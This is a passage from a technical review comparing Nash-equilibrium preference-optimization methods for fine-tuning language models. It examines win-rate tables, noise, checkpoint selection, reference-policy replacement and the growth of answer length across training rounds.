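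Tsai and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with SPPO. The trained model scored 31.3%, slightly below the starting model's 31.7%. They tuned only the learning rate and drew no conclusion about the method.

Zhou and colleagues report the most detailed curves. They trained Gemma-2-2B with six algorithms for ten epochs each, using β = 0.1 for all six. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference policy, based on ten responses to each of 100 prompts.

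| Epoch | EGPO | Nash-MD | Plain regularized update | Online IPO | MPO | Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 | 53.3 |
| 2 | 70.3 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 60.6 | 58.8 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 74.4 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 53.4 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 68.4 | 68.0 | 65.4 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 76.9 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 54.3 |
| 6 | 76.4 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
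| 7 | 75.7 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 71.9 | 54.6 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 71.8 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 55.1 |
| 9 | 74.9 | 72.7 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| 10 | 75.2 | 72.9 | 70.7 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 53.1 |

Nash-MD-PG's scores hardly change after the first epoch, so their standard deviation of 1.1 points is a rough measure of the noise. EGPO's scores from the fourth epoch on vary by 0.9 points around 76.0%, which is within the noise, so by this measure EGPO has stabilized. The plain regularized update has also stabilized, at about 71.4% from the sixth epoch, and so has Online IPO, at about 65.6%.

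These plateaus cannot all be the equilibrium. With a tabular policy, the three methods have the same target because they use the same β, reference policy and judge. If all three had reached it, they would have the same win rate against the reference. For EGPO and the plain update, this argument largely applies to a network too, since any policy where the plain update stops moving is also one where EGPO stops moving. A network could have several such policies, but a simpler explanation is that the learning rate, which declines linearly towards zero after a warm-up, became too small before at least one of the methods reached the equilibrium.

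EGPO led the plain update by 7 points after one epoch. Looking ahead is unlikely to explain this, because it makes little difference when steps are small. All the methods had the same nominal learning rate, but the optimizer may have turned it into larger effective steps for EGPO. Running the plain update at a higher learning rate would test this.

### Replacing the reference policy

MPO's curve differs from the others in the table. Its win rate stays between 57% and 59% for six epochs, jumps by 13 points in the seventh, and then falls by 5.6 points over the last three. Both changes are well outside the noise. A jump between two levels would be expected when MPO replaces its frozen opponent and reference, but the published hyperparameters do not include the replacement interval.

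This run nearly replicates the safety experiment by Wang and colleagues. Both used a Gemma model with about two billion parameters, prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and a judge trained on the same mixture of preference data. Wang and colleagues saw steady improvement over three rounds, while Zhou and colleagues saw one large improvement and then a partial reversal. But the two groups used different measures, and a falling win rate against the original reference does not by itself mean that the policy is moving away from equilibrium.

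Wang and colleagues tested whether replacing the reference helps by training another version that kept the original reference throughout, and it did significantly worse. They point out that a fixed reference should lead only to the equilibrium of the regularized game, and write that the results confirm this.

The results do not locate an equilibrium of either game. A fixed reference limits how far the policy can move. At β = 0.2, the odds between two responses at the regularized equilibrium can differ from the reference's odds by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 150. Each replacement of the reference allows another factor of 150, so the limit after three rounds is about 3 million. If the starting model often gives unsafe answers, the freedom to move further from it will improve the safety score whether or not the policy approaches an equilibrium. A run with a fixed reference and β = 0.067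 would have the same overall limit as three rounds at β = 0.2, so comparing the two would help separate the effect of moving further from the effect of approaching an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues followed the effect of a new reference for much longer. In their 2024 experiments, they trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 updates, or seven passes over the prompts, and compared the checkpoints with a fixed pool of the best model from each of seven methods. Each update took about five hours on eight GPUs, so a full run took almost nine days.

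Iterative IPO improved fastest at first. After the first pass (six updates), it fell behind the other methods and its answers quickly grew longer. INPO with the weaker penalty made little progress between updates 12 and 24, and declined slightly at times. Both versions of INPO declined after update 30. COMAL shared its first 12 updates with the weaker-penalty version of INPO, then replaced the reference and kept improving until the sixth pass.

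These curves show that results from only three rounds can be misleading. An experiment that stopped after three updates would have ended halfway through the first pass, while iterative IPO was still improving fastest. INPO's published runs also stop after three rounds, too early to show the late decline.

It is unclear whether the decline is part of an oscillation, which would include a recovery, because the runs end 12 updates after the decline begins. In rock-paper-scissors, the plain regularized update with β = 0.1 and η = 0.5 takes about 42 steps to circle the equilibrium once, as many as the entire run. The earlier dip in weaker-penalty INPO most resembles an oscillation, but it is slight. COMAL did improve for longer, although its step size also changed when the reference did.

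### The best checkpoint and the last one

Last-iterate theorems apply to the final policy, but two of these papers base their main comparisons on other checkpoints. Liu and colleagues compare each method's best checkpoint, and Zhou and colleagues compare the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the best of seven equally good checkpoints scores, on average, about 1.5 points above their true level. EGPO's best score, 77.4% at the eighth epoch, is 1.4 points above its average from the fourth epoch on, so chance alone could have made that epoch look best.

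The choice of checkpoint matters little for most of the methods, because their curves are flat by the end, but it hides MPO's decline. MPO's selected checkpoints, from the seventh and eighth epochs, are within three points of Nash-MD's, but at the tenth epoch MPO is at 66.3% and Nash-MD is at 72.9%. EGPO would still lead with 75.2%.

Choosing the best checkpoint is sensible for a developer with a good validation measure, but it makes the theoretical guarantee less useful, because a method that reaches a good policy and then leaves it can do as well as one that converges. Liu and colleagues also compare final checkpoints and report that COMAL's stability gives it a significant advantage there. Among the best checkpoints, its advantage is small. COMAL's average win rate against the pool is 60.9%, compared with 59.2% for INPO with a weaker penalty, 58.2% for INPO with a stronger penalty, and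 53.6% for iterative IPO.

### Head-to-head results without a cycle

Zhou and colleagues base their claim that their judge is non-transitive on four direct comparisons between the selected checkpoints of MPO and Nash-MD. MPO won all four, although both of its checkpoints do slightly worse against the reference than Nash-MD's do.

| MPO checkpoint | Nash-MD checkpoint | Nash-MD's lead against the reference | MPO's win rate in the direct comparison |
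|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 7 | Epoch 8 | 0.9 points | 53.6% |
| Epoch 7 | Epoch 10 | 1.0 points | 52.7% |
| Epoch 8 | Epoch 8 | 2.6 points | 51.7% |
| Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 | 2.7 points | 50.8% |

No single pair is strong evidence, because Nash-MD's lead against the reference is within the noise where MPO clearly wins the direct comparison, and is larger only where the direct comparison is nearly a tie. The overall pattern is more convincing, because MPO also does better than expected against other trained models. It beats both checkpoints of the plain regularized update, and its epoch-7 model wins 49.4% of comparisons with EGPO's epoch-5 model, even though EGPO's model does 5 points better against the reference.

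But a judge with consistent preferences can produce such results. Suppose every response has a quality score and the judge always prefers the higher one. The reference always scores 2. Policy X scores 3 with probability 0.73 and 1 otherwise, and policy Y scores 4 with probability 0.72 and 0 otherwise. X beats the reference 73% of the time and Y beats it 72% of the time, yet Y beats X 72% of the time. This reversal happens because each policy produces a range of responses, and varied prompts can have the same effect.

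The checkpoints also don't form a cycle. Every checkpoint beats all those from methods later in this order: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, the plain regularized update, Online IPO and Nash-MD-PG, with the reference last. The table therefore contains no example of the rock-paper-scissors preferences that the convergence theorems are meant to handle.

Tiapkin and colleagues also found a consistent ranking. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with a two-billion-parameter judge and evaluated the final models with a separate 27-billion-parameter judge. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with Online IPO, 53.4% with Online DPO and 94.3% with the model before preference training. The 99.9% confidence intervals extend at most 1.7 points either way, so the ranking is secure for these models. The intervals do not include the variation a new training run would add.

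Online DPO beat Online IPO in this experiment, 52.8% to 47.2%, although it was the method that diverged in the bandit test. So behaviour in a small game doesn't reliably predict how language models will rank. The experiment compared only final models, so it doesn't show whether Nash Prox's training curve was smoother than the others, which is the benefit its theory predicts.

### DNO's scores and the growth in length

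Tsai and colleagues give round-by-round scores for six DNO runs. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4o, in percent, with the average answer length in characters in brackets. GPT-4o was also the judge. Before training, Llama scored 31.7% (2,237 characters) and Mistral 6.8% (1,375 characters).

| Model | Annotator in training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
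| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 39.0 (3,281) | 41.6 (3,626) | 45.3 (3,786) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 37.4 (2,763) | 40.0 (3,025) | 40.1 (3,185) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning first | GPT-4o | 36.9 (2,092) | 38.9 (2,285) | 44.9 (4,342) |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 9.9 (2,424) | 13.6 (5,365) | 18.4 (7,506) |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large | 16.4 (8,264) | 14.3 (5,365) | 16.3 (7,699) |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning first | GPT-4o | 10.2 (2,078) | 11.4 (1,768) | 12.6 (2,030) |

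The first Llama run's win rate, without the length adjustment, clearly improved, rising from 35.5% to 48.3%, or about five standard errors. The gains in the second and third rounds were 1.6 and 3.6 points, each within about one and a half standard errors, so it is unclear from these scores whether improvement was slowing down.

The run with Mistral Large as annotator is the only one whose score falls and then recovers. Both the adjusted and the raw score fall by about 2 points, roughly one standard error. Against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, the adjusted score hardly changes (38.7%, 39.2% and 38.7%). The reported answer lengths swing more strikingly, dropping sharply in the second round and then rising again, but they are poor evidence of oscillation. The second-round average of 5,365 characters is identical to the other Mistral run's, even though that run had a different annotator and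 different scores. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Results can also depend on the opponent. Between its second and third rounds, the Mistral model trained with GPT-4o's labels gained 5.1 points in raw win rate against GPT-4o and lost 2.3 against GPT-4-0613. Tsai and colleagues suggest that training on GPT-4o's answers made the model's style more like GPT-4o's, and that this may affect the judge differently depending on the opponent. The 2.3-point loss is also small enough to be noise.

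The clearest trend in these runs is that answers got longer. Llama's answers grew by about 70% in the run with the highest score. Mistral's became more than five times as long with GPT-4o as the annotator, and six times as long after a single round with Mistral Large. The annotator's rating prompt did not explicitly control for length, so longer answers may have won training pairs because of their length. Length could have had less influence in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, which cut off responses at 64 tokens during training.

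Even with the length adjustment, it is unclear how much of the gain is real. In the third round of the Llama run that began with supervised fine-tuning, answers almost doubled in length. The raw score rose by 0.9 points and the adjusted score by 6.0, although an adjustment designed to remove the advantage of long answers would normally shrink the gain. Tsai and colleagues have not validated the adjustment for answers this long, and they list a comparison at matched lengths among the most important missing tests.

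Scores may vary more between runs than between rounds. Tsai and colleagues trained Llama three times with GPT-4o as annotator, five samples per prompt and a minimum margin of two points, though with different scripts and training budgets. The final scores were 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. This 7.6-point range is larger than the combined gain from the second and third rounds of the main run.

They also note that none of their experiments evaluated the uniform mixture of policies, the only policy that DNO's equilibrium guarantee covers. The mixture plays a policy chosen at random from the run, so its raw win rate is the average of the policies' published win rates. In the theoretical algorithm, a three-round mixture consists of the starting model and the models after the first two rounds. For the main Llama run, this mixture would beat GPT-4o 41.1% of the time, while the last model does so 48.3%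 of the time. A developer would choose the last model based on these figures, but these win rates do not show which of the two is closer to equilibrium.
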